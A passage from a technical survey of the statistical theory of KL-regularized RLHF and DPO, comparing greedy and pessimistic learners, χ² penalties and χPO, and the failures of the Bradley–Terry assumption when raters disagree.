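Including the proof's large constants and setting δ = 0.1 raises the number of labels needed for a guarantee of 0.05 from 12,000 to about 26 million. The result is still better by a factor of SA than the 2025 bound for general reward classes applied to this setting. For a language model, SA is so large that the guarantee is vacuous, as PEPO's is because of its |A|² factor. Only the versions for general reward classes, which replace SA·C* with D²_π* and log(𝓝), could apply.

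### The hardest problems in each regime

*On the Optimal Sample Complexity* proves lower bounds that match both rates up to a factor of log A. A different kind of problem is hard in each regime.

When n is large relative to η²·SA·C*, the learner has to estimate the rewards of many responses accurately. Take one prompt and a uniform reference policy. Up to half of the responses have a reward of either ½ + Δ or ½ − Δ, with an unknown sign for each, and the others have a reward of exactly ½. The optimal policy raises the probability of each better response slightly and lowers that of each worse one, so every sign matters. A wrong sign costs about η·Δ²/A. Each response has about n/A labels, and a Δ of about √(A/n) is too small to detect with that many. The learner therefore gets a constant fraction of the signs wrong, and its total loss is of order

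A · η·Δ²/A = η·Δ² ≈ η·A/n.

Poor coverage multiplies the loss. Suppose the reference policy gives one well-understood response probability 1 − 1/C and divides the rest evenly among the uncertain ones. If the well-understood response is worse by log(C − 1)/η, the optimal policy still gives the uncertain responses half its probability. They receive only 1/C of the labels, so the loss grows by a factor of about C. Repeating this example independently at S prompts introduces the factor S.

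When n is smaller, the penalty matters little and the learner mainly needs to find a good response. The usual proof compares two problems that differ in the reward of one response, which is the single best response in one of the problems. It gives √(C*/n) without the factor A, because with a uniform reference policy and a single best response, C* is already close to A when η is large.

The paper instead uses problems with many equally good responses. Suppose K of the A responses have reward ½ − Δ and the other A − K have reward ½ + Δ. A learner scored on reward alone can compete with the policy that always gives one good response, whose density ratio is A. With even a slight KL penalty, the optimal policy spreads probability over all the good responses, so C* is only about A/(A − K). If K = 2A/3, C* is about 3 however large A is.

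The learner still struggles to find a good response. Take two problems that differ by exchanging one good response with one bad one. When Δ is about √(A/n), they produce nearly the same data, so the learner picks a response about as often in the problem where it is bad as in the problem where it is good. Counting over all such exchanges shows that on some problem the learner picks a bad response with probability at least of order K/A, and loses

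(K/A) · √(A/n) = K/√(A·n),

up to logarithms. For K = 2A/3 this is of order √(A/n), with C* fixed at 3. The factor A in the regularized bound therefore partly reflects a smaller coefficient. With 300 responses of which 200 are bad, the reward-only theory has a coefficient of 300 and a rate of √(300/n), while the regularized theory has C* = 3 and a rate of √(900/n).

The proof of the second lower bound also has large constants, so the bound applies to no value of n unless η is at least about 186·log A, or 204 for three responses. The worked example, at η = 20, illustrates how the formulas scale, but this theorem does not prove the example's numbers below 12,000 labels.

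### Changing the penalty

The fast rate comes from the curvature of the penalty, so a penalty that curves more might need less coverage. Zhao, Ji and colleagues prove this for the χ² divergence and others like it. With a χ² penalty of strength 1/η, the greedy learner's penalized gap is at most of order

η · E_ref[e²],

where the average is over responses from π_ref, the same source as the data. Coverage drops out, and about η·log(𝓝)/g labels are enough without subtracting any width.

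The comparator has also changed. Under the χ² penalty with rewards between 0 and 1, the optimal policy raises the probability of any response by a factor of at most 1 + η. At η = 20 that limit is 21, whereas under the KL penalty it is 485 million. The learner needs no coverage assumption partly because it is compared with a policy that stays close to the data.

Some methods instead use the forward KL divergence, KL(π_ref‖π), which averages over responses from the reference policy and becomes infinite if π drops any of them. The best policy is then

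π*(a) = β · π_ref(a)/(λ − r(a)),

where the constant λ makes the probabilities sum to one. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability*, prove that a pessimistic learner needs at most about η·(C*)²·SA/g labels for finite S and A, and that every learner needs at least about η·SA/g on some problem. How the requirement should depend on C* is still open. As with the usual KL penalty, the slower 1/√n rate returns when the penalty is weak.

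### What a penalized gap says about true reward

Suppose the learned policy has a penalized gap of at most g. Rearranging the definition of J_β gives, for any comparator π,

J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ g + β · [KL(π‖π_ref) − KL(π̂‖π_ref)] ≤ g + β · KL(π‖π_ref).

The last term does not shrink with more labels. In the worked example, β is 0.05. If the comparator always gives one response that the reference policy gives 10% of the time, its KL divergence is log 10, or about 2.3, and the last term is 0.115. With 12,000 labels, the bound on the loss of true reward is 0.165. With 1.2 million labels, g falls to 0.0005, but the bound is still above 0.115.

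The learner can weaken the penalty as the data grows, but that removes the advantage. To guarantee a loss of at most ε in true reward, it can allow ε/2 for g and ε/2 for the penalty term, which requires η = 2K/ε for a comparator with a divergence of K nats. The slower bound guarantees g ≤ ε/2 at about 4·SA·C*/ε² labels, whereas the fast regime starts only at about 4K²·SA·C*/ε². If K is greater than 1, the learner reaches its target before the fast regime begins, and the number of labels it needs is again proportional to 1/ε².

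Comparing true reward with that of π* instead of an arbitrary comparator removes the constant term, but this comparison also loses the fast rate. The penalized gap equals β·KL(π̂‖π*), so Pinsker's inequality, which bounds the difference between two distributions by the square root of their KL divergence, gives

|J(π*) − J(π̂)| ≤ √(η·g/2)

for rewards between 0 and 1. When g falls like 1/n, this falls like 1/√n. The loss is also real in simple cases. If the learner in the three-response example underestimates B by 0.01, its true reward falls by 0.005, about 40 times the loss in penalized value. When it overestimates B by 0.1, its true reward rises by 0.048, but the additional KL penalty outweighs the gain.

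The usefulness of the fast rate therefore depends on why the developer uses a penalty. If departing from the reference model is undesirable in itself, for example because the developer wants varied answers, the penalized gap is the right measure. If the penalty is only a safeguard against errors in the reward, reaching a given true reward still takes on the order of 1/ε² labels.

The same difference appears when labellers keep their judgements private. Wu, Thareja and colleagues (2025), in *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy*, study comparisons in which each label flips at random with probability 1/(exp(τ) + 1) before the learner receives it. A smaller τ means more privacy. At τ = 1, about 27% of labels flip, and 10,000 labels carry about as much information as 2,100 accurate ones. Their pessimistic learner has a penalized gap of order 1/((exp(τ) − 1)²·n) if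 the data covers π*, and they prove a matching lower bound. For reward without the penalty, they cite earlier results with a gap of order 1/((exp(τ) − 1)·√n).

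## Whether a KL penalty alone protects against poorly covered responses

The pessimistic learners in the previous section subtract a width from each estimated reward before they apply the KL penalty. Standard RLHF and DPO use only the penalty. Huang and colleagues argue that the KL penalty is too weak to protect against poorly covered responses and should be replaced by the χ² divergence. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* proves that a greedy learner with a KL penalty reaches the fast 1/n rate without subtracting a width. The two results are compatible because they concern different gaps and treat β differently.

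### How fast the penalty and the error grow

If a policy always gives one response, and that response has probability p under π_ref, then the policy's KL divergence from π_ref is log(1/p) and its χ² divergence is ½(1/p − 1). By the change-of-measure inequality, the policy's estimated reward can be wrong by up to √(1/p) times the root-mean-square error on the data.

| Policy | Probability under π_ref | KL divergence | χ² divergence | Error multiplier |
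|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 0.1 | 2.3 | 4.5 | 3.2 |
| Always C | 0.001 | 6.9 | 499.5 | 32 |
| Always a one-in-a-million response | 0.000001 | 13.8 | 500,000 | 1,000 |

Moving from B to C multiplies the possible error by 10, while the χ² divergence rises 111-fold and the KL divergence only threefold. In general, a policy's KL divergence is at most log C^π, but the possible error grows like √(C^π). So for rare enough responses, the possible error exceeds any fixed multiple of the KL penalty.

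The three-response example shows the effect on the learned policy. The KL-regularized optimum for the estimated rewards 0.50, 0.70 and 0.75 is as follows.

| Penalty | A | B | C | Estimated reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 90% | 10% | 0.1% | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| η = 20 (β = 0.05) | 14% | 84% | 2% | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| η = 30 (β = 0.033) | 2% | 94% | 4% | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| η = 100 (β = 0.01) | about 0 | 40% | 60% | 0.73 | 0.46 |

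The penalty works well at η = 20. Since C's estimate is only 0.05 above B's, the optimum multiplies C's probability relative to B's by exp(0.05 × 20), or about 2.7, and C stays rare. At η = 100 the factor is about 148, so C becomes more likely than B even though it is 100 times rarer under the reference policy. The true reward peaks near η = 30 and falls below the reference policy's once η passes about 88. If C's estimate were 1.2 instead of 0.75, it would fall below the reference policy's at an η of about 8. The safe range of η depends on how far off the estimates are, which the learner does not know.

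### Why the χ² penalty cancels the learned policy's error

Write D(π) for D_χ²(π‖π_ref), and let Δ again be the root-mean-square error in the predicted reward difference between two responses from π_ref. Since C^π − 1 = 2·D(π), the earlier inequality for reward differences becomes very simple. For every policy π, the error in its estimated advantage over the reference policy is at most

Δ · √D(π).

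Suppose the learner maximizes Ĵ(π) − β·D(π). Its own policy π̂ may look better than it is by Δ·√D(π̂), but the learner has already paid β·D(π̂) for it. The difference Δ·√D − β·D is largest when √D = Δ/(2β), where it equals Δ²/(4β). However far the learned policy moves, the overestimate that survives the penalty never exceeds this number. Adding the comparator's own error and penalty gives

J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ Δ·√D(π) + β·D(π) + Δ²/(4β).

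The right side contains no coverage term for π̂, so single-policy coverage is enough. The same argument fails for the KL penalty because Δ·√D − β·KL has no useful upper bound.

In the three-response example, the only error is the 0.45 on C, which makes Δ about 0.02. For the comparator that always answers B, the term Δ·√D(π) is 0.042 whatever β is. The other two terms move in opposite directions as β changes.

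| β | Cost of the penalty, β·D(π) | Surviving overestimate, Δ²/(4β) | Total bound | Actual loss, χ² penalty | Actual loss, KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.225 | 0.002 | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| 0.005 | 0.023 | 0.020 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.40 |
| 0.0005 | 0.002 | 0.200 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.40 |

At β = 0.05, the χ² penalty is a worse choice than the KL penalty because it holds the policy too close to the reference. But with the χ² penalty, β can be off by a factor of ten in either direction without serious harm. The learned policy becomes worse than the reference only when β falls below about 0.00011 with the χ² penalty, compared with 0.011 with the KL penalty.

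The best β for a given comparator is Δ/(2·√D(π)), which makes the bound 2Δ·√D(π), twice the comparator's own error. This matches the guarantee for the learner that subtracts explicit widths, whose loss is at most twice the comparator's average width. The χ² learner computes no widths and instead uses the density ratio as a stand-in for uncertainty, on the reasoning that responses with a high ratio are rare in the data.

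The derivation also does not depend on the source of Δ. If labellers consistently overrate C, the bound still holds, provided the learner sets β for an error of that size rather than for the smaller error expected from the number of labels. The bound also holds for heavy-tailed reward errors, as long as their variance under π_ref is finite.

### χ² preference optimization

A developer could fit a reward model and run PPO with the χ² penalty instead of the KL penalty. Huang and colleagues analyze that version too, but their main algorithm, χ² preference optimization (χPO), drops the reward model, as DPO does.

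In DPO, the reward is β·log w plus a constant for each prompt, where w = π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x). Under a χ² penalty, the reward is instead β·w plus a constant, but only for responses with nonzero probability. The χ² optimum can give a response zero probability, as it does for A in the example at β = 0.005. When w is zero, we can't tell from it how bad the response is.

Huang and colleagues fix this by penalizing both divergences at once, with the same β. The relation becomes

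r(x,a) = β·φ(w) + constant, where φ(w) = w + log w.

The logarithm goes to minus infinity as w approaches zero, so every response keeps some probability and the relation holds everywhere. For large w the linear term dominates, and this is the source of the pessimism. χPO then maximizes the likelihood of the labels under

P(a ≻ b | x) = σ( clip[ β·φ(w_a) − β·φ(w_b) ] ),

where the clipping keeps the difference between −2R and 2R, and R is the largest possible reward. Apart from the clipping, the code differs from DPO's only in the function φ. The logarithm serves only to make the relation invertible, and the guarantee is the same if any weight between 0 and 1, other than 0 itself, multiplies it.

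The χ² penalty limits density ratios to 1 + R/β, and the mixed penalty keeps this limit up to constant factors. Under the KL penalty, the limit is exp(R/β). With R = 1 and β = 0.01, these limits are 101 and about 10⁴³. A response with a probability of one in a million under the reference policy can reach about one in 10,000 under the mixed penalty, but nearly 1 under the KL penalty.

The theorem assumes the Bradley–Terry model, with both compared responses drawn from π_ref. It also assumes that the policy class Π contains the optimum for the mixed penalty at the chosen β, and that implicit reward differences never exceed a number V. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, for all comparators π at once and up to a constant factor,

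J(π) − J(π̂) ≲ V·e^(2R)·√(C^π·L/n) + β·C^π + V²·e^(4R)·L/(β·n),

where L = log(|Π|/δ). The gap counts reward only. The three terms are the ones in the derivation above, with an error of order 1/√n in place of Δ.

That derivation doesn't yet cover χPO, which has no separate estimate r̂ for its policy to optimize. Huang and colleagues fill the gap with a short lemma showing that any policy that gives every response some probability is the exact optimum of the penalized objective for its own implicit reward β·φ(w). Fitting the labels makes this reward accurate on the data, and the lemma ensures that the policy already accounts for the χ² penalty for moving away from the data.

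For one chosen comparator, setting β proportional to 1/√(C^π·n) balances the last two terms and gives a gap of order √(C^π/n). Without knowing C^π, the learner can set β proportional to 1/√n, which gives a gap of order C^π/√n. For a comparator with C^π = 10, the second choice needs ten times as many comparisons to reach the same gap. Liu and colleagues' DPO-plus-SFT method similarly needs more comparisons when the coverage is unknown. Huang and colleagues prove that some β achieves the better rate for every comparator at once, but its value depends on unknown rewards, and they know of no way to find it from data.

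The limit V forces every policy in Π to have a density ratio of at most about V/β, which amounts to all-policy coverage. The theorem still improves on an ordinary all-policy bound. When β is proportional to 1/√n, these ratios can be as large as √n, and the ordinary bound would then shrink only like n^(−1/4). With 10,000 comparisons and constants aside, that is 0.1, whereas the theorem gives 0.01.

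### What the χ² penalty gives up

The χ² divergence measures uncertainty only by density ratios, so it ignores what a reward model can learn about one response from another. For example, if the reference policy never gives answers that are both correct and polite, the χ² penalty treats such answers as completely unknown, although a linear reward model could evaluate them accurately. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that some other methods have guarantees with finer coverage measures, and that their own techniques do not seem to achieve such guarantees.

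The χ² divergence also grows much faster with length than the KL divergence. For the earlier policy that picks one of two equally likely tokens 60% of the time, the KL divergence adds up over positions, to about 2 nats for 100 tokens and 10 nats for 500. The χ² divergence compounds, to about 25 for 100 tokens and 160 million for 500. Even if the developer wants this modest change of style, a χ² penalty nearly forbids it in long answers unless β is tiny. The penalty is the right size for the worst possible pattern of errors, where the reward model errs most on the responses the policy favours. Real reward models may do better.

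### A problem where DPO needs the right β

Huang and colleagues compare the two penalties on one prompt with four responses. The learner has n comparisons of responses from π_ref and must choose between two candidate reward functions, the first of which is the true one.

| Response | Probability under π_ref | True reward | Wrong candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₀ | 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| a₁ | 1/(2n) | 1 | 0 |
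| a₂ | 1/(2n) | 0 | 1 |
| a₃ | the rest | 0 | 0 |

In about 13% of datasets, neither a₁ nor a₂ appears. The candidates then fit the labels equally well, and the learner may pick the wrong one. No learner can identify a₁ from such data, but always answering a₀ is a reasonable target because its average density ratio is only 2.

If the learner picks the wrong candidate, DPO with β ≤ 1/(2·log n) gives a₂ at least as much probability as a₀ and loses at least about a quarter of a point compared with always answering a₀, however large n is. With n = 10,000 and β = 0.01, DPO almost always answers a₂ and loses 0.5. With the same β and the same wrong reward, χPO answers a₂ about 0.2% of the time and loses 0.001.

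The example also offers another explanation of why DPO often lowers the probability of both preferred and rejected responses. When β is below the threshold, DPO moves probability from every response in the dataset to a₂, which no labeller saw. Huang and colleagues trace this to the restricted reward class, which lets the learner extrapolate confidently from a₀ and a₃ to a₂. χPO raises the probability of a₀ in the same situation.

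On this prompt alone, DPO can still do well if β is chosen carefully. At β = 1/log n, which is 0.109 for 10,000 comparisons, it loses only about 0.01. Huang and colleagues use a more elaborate construction to cover every β, but adding a second prompt is enough to show the difficulty. Suppose the two prompts are equally common, and the new one has two responses that π_ref gives equally often, with known rewards that differ by 1/log n. If β is above 1/(2·log n), DPO gives the worse response at least about 12% of the time, so its average loss over the two prompts is at least about 0.06/log n. If β is lower, DPO's loss on the first prompt does not shrink as n grows.

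Whenever the learner picks the wrong candidate, DPO's loss therefore shrinks no faster than 1/log n for any β, where n is the number of comparisons, so halving the loss can require squaring n. On the same problem, χPO's guarantee bounds the loss at a rate of 1/√n.

### Why the greedy learner still has a guarantee

The Bradley–Terry theorem in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* covers a learner that returns the KL-regularized optimum for the maximum-likelihood reward. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a finite class of 𝓝 reward functions that contains the true one, the penalized gap is at most g with probability at least 1 − δ once

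n ≥ 6·η·e^(2η+1)·C·log(𝓝/δ)/g.

The coefficient C is the largest ratio, over pairs of responses, between a pair's probability under π_ref and its probability in the data. If the responses come from π_ref and the dataset reflects its probabilities, C is 1. The paper describes this as single-policy coverage, but the data must cover the reference policy, not the optimal one. In the usual setting, the theorem therefore doesn't require the data to cover any good policy.

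The KL penalty makes this possible because it gives both the greedy learner's policy and the optimal policy the form π ∝ π_ref·exp(η·f), with f between 0 and 1. Any policy of this form has density ratios to π_ref between e^(−η) and e^η. The previous section's bound on the penalized gap, η·E_πγ[e²], averages the squared error under an unknown policy π_γ that also has this form. This average is at most e^η times the average under π_ref, which comparisons of responses from π_ref make small. All-policy coverage thus holds automatically, with coefficient e^η.

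The theorem contains e^(2η) because its proof applies a factor of e^η to each of the two responses in a comparison. Only one of them comes from π_γ, and the other already comes from π_ref, so a single e^η is enough. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* gives the greedy rate in that form, as η·e^η·log(𝓝)/n. The difference greatly changes the number of comparisons that guarantees success, as shown below for C = 1, log(𝓝/δ) = 10 and a target gap of 0.05.

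| η | β | With e^(2η) | With e^η |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 24,000 | 8,900 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 360,000 | 48,000 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 16 trillion | 720 million |
| 20 | 0.05 | 10²² | 32 trillion |

The greedy paper leaves open whether the exponential factor is necessary, but a small example shows that it is for a greedy learner in the worst case. Suppose every response to a prompt has a true reward of 0, and the reward class contains the true reward function and one wrong candidate. The wrong candidate assigns a reward of 1 to a single response that π_ref produces with probability 1/n. That response appears in about two of the n comparisons, and each of those labels is a coin toss because the true rewards are equal. In about a third of datasets, the response wins often enough for the wrong candidate to fit the labels better than the true reward function.

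If η = log n, the greedy learner then gives this response half the time. Its penalized gap is about 0.42 at n = 10,000 and approaches 0.5 as n and η grow together. So n = e^η comparisons do not guarantee a small gap, which matches the exponent in the sharper version of the upper bound. The gap is entirely KL penalty, since every response has zero true reward. A pessimistic learner values each policy at the lowest value that any reward function in its confidence set gives it. If the set contains the true reward function, this learner stays at the reference policy, which is optimal here.

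*On the Optimal Sample Complexity* describes the greedy result as having "an exponentially worse dependence on the inverse regularization intensity", η. The bound for its pessimistic algorithm, KL-PCB, instead depends on C*, the optimal policy's largest density ratio relative to π_ref. C* can also be as large as e^η, but only if the optimal policy relies on responses that π_ref rarely gives. The greedy bound grows exponentially in η even when the optimal policy is well covered. When an excellent response is rare under π_ref, both learners need very large datasets.

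### The range of β where the KL penalty is enough

The greedy theorem holds β fixed and includes the KL penalty in the gap, whereas Huang and colleagues measure only reward, and their rate requires β to shrink roughly like 1/√n. At β = 1/√n, the greedy theorem's factor is at least exp(√n), so its bound is vacuous.

For rewards between 0 and 1, the threshold is near β = 1/log n. If η is comfortably below log n, then e^η is much smaller than n, and the greedy learner has a small penalized gap. At η = log n, the learner can fail. The threshold for β falls very slowly as n grows.

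| Comparisons | 1/log n |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.109 |
| 1 million | 0.072 |
| 100 million | 0.054 |

These are rough values, because the constants, the size of the reward class and the target gap all push the proven range of β higher. The danger comes from responses whose probability under π_ref lies between e^(−η) and 1/n, which are too rare for the data to evaluate but common enough for the KL-regularized optimum to promote. When β is above the threshold, no such responses exist.

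A developer who values closeness to the reference model for its own sake can keep β above the threshold and skip explicit pessimism. If only true reward matters, the bound still includes the comparator's penalty β·KL(π‖π_ref), which is 0.17 for the policy that always answers B when β is 0.072. Reducing this penalty to 0.05 requires η = 1/β = 46, which makes e^η about 10²⁰. For the same loss, χPO's sample requirement is proportional to C^π/0.05², which is 4,000 here, multiplied by its own constants and the logarithm of the class size.

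The line also assumes that the estimated rewards stay within their range. A reward model can enforce this by clipping its scores. In DPO, the implicit reward β·log(π/π_ref) has no built-in limit, so training can push the density ratio π/π_ref above e^η, the bound on which the greedy proof depends. In practice, the strength of the penalty depends on the range of the learned reward divided by β, not on β alone. At β = 0.1, the penalty is ten times weaker relative to the rewards when they span ten points instead of one.

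The experiments in the greedy paper do not test this dividing line. They simulate online learning with six responses and η between 1 and 3. Greedy sampling converged at about the same rate as methods that add an exploration bonus, but had slightly higher total regret (the sum of the penalized gaps over all rounds).

Later work on greedy sampling sharpens the online theory. Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, study a learner that refits the reward after every label and samples its next response from the KL-regularized optimum. Earlier bounds on its regret contained the eluder dimension, which measures how long a class of reward functions can keep producing predictions that past data does not settle and can be very large for rich classes. Wang and colleagues remove it. For direct reward labels, their bound is of order

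η·e^(2η)·log T·log(𝓝T/δ)

after T rounds. The density-ratio limit again does the work, since every past policy gave each response a probability within a factor e^(2η) of its current one, so the old labels cover the new policy. The exponential factor remains. Wang and colleagues find that greedy sampling has the better guarantee when the penalty is strong, and that an explicit exploration bonus has the better one as the penalty weakens. These bounds do not carry over to a fixed dataset, because the online learner keeps receiving labels on the responses it has started to favour.

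## When people do not choose by the Bradley–Terry model

The guarantees for both greedy and pessimistic learners assume that every choice follows the Bradley–Terry model with a single reward function, and that the learner's function class contains that function.

The assumption that the reward class contains the true reward and the assumption that people choose by the Bradley–Terry model can each fail alone. A linear class that leaves out an interaction between features can miss the true reward even if labellers choose exactly by the Bradley–Terry model. *Mind the Gap* (2026) notes that no scalar reward can capture preferences that form a cycle, so the Bradley–Terry assumption fails for such preferences even if the class contains every possible reward function.

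### Where the proofs use the true reward

A pessimistic guarantee requires that the pessimistic estimate of the learned policy's value be no higher than its true value. The max-min learner is sure to meet this requirement only if its confidence set contains the true reward. Otherwise the minimum over the set can exceed the true value, and the proof fails. The online analysis in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* also uses a confidence set, but only in the proof, because the learner acts on the plain estimate.

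When the labels don't follow the Bradley–Terry model, enough data will typically exclude the true reward from the confidence set. The set keeps every reward function whose log-likelihood is within ζ of the best, and ζ does not grow with the number of comparisons n. This happens because the true reward fits the labels worse than the best-fitting reward does, by some fixed amount per comparison, so the gap in log-likelihood grows in proportion to n and eventually exceeds ζ.

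### What maximum likelihood fits instead

With unlimited labels, maximum likelihood converges to the reward r̄ that fits best on average over the sampled pairs. Let q(a,b) be the frequency with which the data compares a with b. Setting the derivative of the expected log-likelihood to zero gives, for every response a,

Σ q(a,b) · [P(a ≻ b) − σ(r̄(a) − r̄(b))] = 0, summing over all b.

The fitted reward reproduces each response's overall win rate against the opponents it faced in the data, but not necessarily its win rate against any one of them. Suppose labellers prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 60% of the time. If the data compares all three pairs equally often, the fitted rewards are equal. If one pair makes up 80% of the comparisons and the other two 10% each, the order of the rewards depends on which pair is compared most.

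| Most frequent pair | Fitted order, best first |
|---|---|
| A and B | A, C, B |
| B and C | B, A, C |
| C and A | C, B, A |

In the first row, the fitted reward for A is 0.33 higher than for B, with C halfway between, so the learner ranks A above C even though labellers prefer C to A. Labelling a new policy's responses also changes q, which can change r̄, the reward to which the fit converges.

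### Two kinds of rater

Suppose each rater follows the Bradley–Terry model, but 60% of raters prefer response X to response Y by 2 units of reward and 40% prefer Y to X by 10. Raters in the first group choose X 88% of the time, and those in the second almost never do, so X wins about 53% of all comparisons. Maximum likelihood gives X a reward 0.11 higher than Y's. But Y's average utility is higher by 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 2 = 2.8 units, assuming that a unit means the same to both groups.

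The error arises because the logistic function flattens at large reward gaps. A gap of 10 is five times a gap of 2, but it moves the win rate only 1.3 times as far from 50%.

No test on the labels, including a held-out test of the reward model, can detect the mistake, because a population in which everyone prefers X by 0.11 would produce the same data. After about a dozen comparisons, a confidence set with ζ = 10 excludes the reward function that puts Y ahead by 2.8. After about 6,000, it excludes every function that ranks Y level with X or higher. The pessimistic learner then chooses X, as the greedy learner does, and both lose 2.8.

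### How the misfit enters a bound

Let e = r̄ − r be the error that remains with unlimited labels, and suppose the learner's widths b cover only the estimation error r̂ − r̄. The usual argument then holds for r̄ in place of r, and converting back to the true reward gives

J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ 2·E_π[b] + E_π̂[e] − E_π[e].

Let Δ̄ be the root-mean-square error of r̄ in reward differences between two responses from π_ref. The change-of-measure inequality from the section on coverage turns the last two terms into

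(Δ̄/√2) · ( √(C^π − 1) + √(C^π̂ − 1) ).

More labels shrink the widths but leave this quantity unchanged. It also contains the learned policy's coverage coefficient, which pessimism had removed from the bound. If Δ̄ is 0.05, a comparator with C^π = 10 contributes 0.11, and a learned policy with C^π̂ = 1,000 contributes 1.1, which is more than the full range of rewards, since they lie between 0 and 1.

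A learner that knew Δ̄ could remove the second coefficient. With a χ² penalty set for an error of that size, the bound becomes √2·Δ̄·√(C^π − 1), or 0.21 here, and more data does not lower it. But the learner cannot determine Δ̄ from the labels. In the example with X and Y, the width must be at least 2.9 at every sample size to cover the true gap, and a learner with that width would disregard any preference that appears in less than 95% of comparisons.

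*Mind the Gap* proves guarantees that hold even when the Bradley–Terry model is false. The guarantees include a term for the misfit, called the minimizability gap, which is zero if the model is correct and the reward class contains the true reward. The gap measures only how badly a reward function fits people's choices, so it can be zero even when the fitted reward favours the response with the lower average utility. This happens in the example of X and Y, where the pooled choices fit a Bradley–Terry model exactly.

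### Hidden differences among raters

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects a label but is not an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity or the instructions the rater followed. They prove that if every pair appears equally often in the data, the fitted reward ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average win rate against the others.

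Their example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and prefer not to read about Pell Grants, an American aid programme for low-income students. Answers that mention the grants therefore get a lower Borda count, although they help low-income students far more than they inconvenience everyone else.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic algorithm can rank responses by average utility for every population, even with unlimited comparisons of every pair. Changing the fitting procedure therefore does not solve the problem in general.

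Their method makes the disagreement visible by learning a distribution of scores for each response instead of a single score. They tested it on a public dataset in which raters judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. On prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, an ordinary reward model trained on both halves preferred the harmful answer to a safe one 25% of the time. One version of the distributional model preferred the harmful answer 32% of the time when scored by its average, but 13% when scored by the 1st percentile of its distribution. Its accuracy in judging helpfulness stayed at 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model. The experiment measured how the models ranked prepared answers and did not train a policy on their scores.

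Using a low percentile is also a form of pessimism, but it lowers the scores of responses on which the labels conflict, while a confidence width lowers the scores of responses that have few labels. Unlike the width, the percentile deduction doesn't disappear as data accumulates. Its success here may be partly due to the dataset, where harmful but helpful answers won under one instruction and lost under the other. In the example with X and Y, the 53% win rate determines only the ratio of the average gap to the spread, so the method cannot measure how strongly the minority feels.

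### The welfare that preference optimization can lose

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) studies how much average utility this can lose. It assumes that each rater follows a Bradley–Terry model with their own reward function, whose values lie between 0 and T (β in the paper). A method's distortion is the highest average utility that any permitted policy achieves, divided by the average utility of the method's own policy, in the worst case over populations and with unlimited data. A policy is permitted if its KL divergence from the reference policy stays within a budget.

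Some loss is unavoidable. Suppose the utility range T is 10, and 1% of raters value one special response at 10 and all others at 0. The remaining 99% value the special response at 0 and the others at 0.02. Every response then wins half its comparisons against every other. The special response has an average utility of 0.1 and the others 0.02, but if each rater gives only one comparison, no method can tell which response is special. With many responses, the loss is a factor of about T/2, which is 5 here. If the range is such that people choose the worst response over the best 1% of the time, T ≈ 4.6 and the unavoidable factor is 2.3.

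Standard RLHF does worse. Without a KL budget, its distortion is at most the square of the unavoidable factor, or about 5.5 at T = 4.6. With a budget, distortion can grow exponentially in T. A numerical version of Gölz and colleagues' construction uses T = 10 and three responses.

| Response | Share of the data | Reward for 999 raters in 1,000 | Reward for the other rater | Average reward | Wins per 1,000 comparisons with c |
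|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.01% | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| b | 0.01% | 0 | 10 | 0.01 | 1.0 |
| c | 99.98% | 10 | 0 | 10.0 | |

Nearly every comparison of a or b is against c. Response b wins slightly more of these because of the one rater in 1,000 who loves it, so maximum likelihood gives b a higher reward than a. This ranking would not matter if the learner could choose c. But suppose the reference policy gives a and b equally often and c almost never, and the learned policy's KL divergence from it is limited to log 2. The learned policy can then answer almost always with a or almost always with b, but it can barely raise the probability of c. It chooses b almost every time and gets a hundredth of the true reward it would get from a.

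The construction needs data from a source very different from the reference policy. Most of the theorems on pessimism assume that the data come from the reference policy itself, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the distortion can be in that case. They also show that if the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently, the distortion of RLHF has no upper limit that depends only on T. They see a risk for Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that fits one Bradley–Terry model to users' votes on language models, because it shows new and highly ranked models more often.

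One method searches for a policy that no permitted alternative beats, without fitting a reward. It achieves the unavoidable factor however the pairs are sampled. But its finite-sample error grows as the rarest response becomes rarer in the data, so the guarantee requires the data to cover every response.

### Constraints instead of a choice model

Adopting a different choice model replaces one assumption about how people choose with another. *Beyond RLHF* (2025) assumes that people choose according to how probable each response is under an ideal language model. Under that assumption, RLHF doesn't converge to the ideal model even if the developer retunes the penalty strength at each sample size.

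Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations*, avoid committing to any choice model. They keep every reward function with values between −1 and 1 that satisfies, for each comparison in the data,

r(preferred) ≥ r(rejected) − ε_r,

where the slack ε_r allows for some inconsistency. These constraints are linear, so finding a reward that meets them is a linear program, a type of problem that computers solve efficiently.

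They show the linear program's advantage with an example of three responses and a labeller who always prefers the third to the second and the second to the first. The data compares the first two often, the last two rarely, and the first and third never. Under this labeller the Bradley–Terry fit has no finite optimum, because larger gaps always fit better, so the limit on the length of the weights determines the ranking. If the frequent pair appears more than about 40 times as often as the rare one, maximum likelihood uses the limited range to separate the frequent pair and ranks the second response highest. Pessimistic maximum likelihood, with widths measured from a baseline of zero, makes the same choice because the third response has less data. The linear program, when it requires a strict gap, ranks the last two responses correctly from a single comparison between them.

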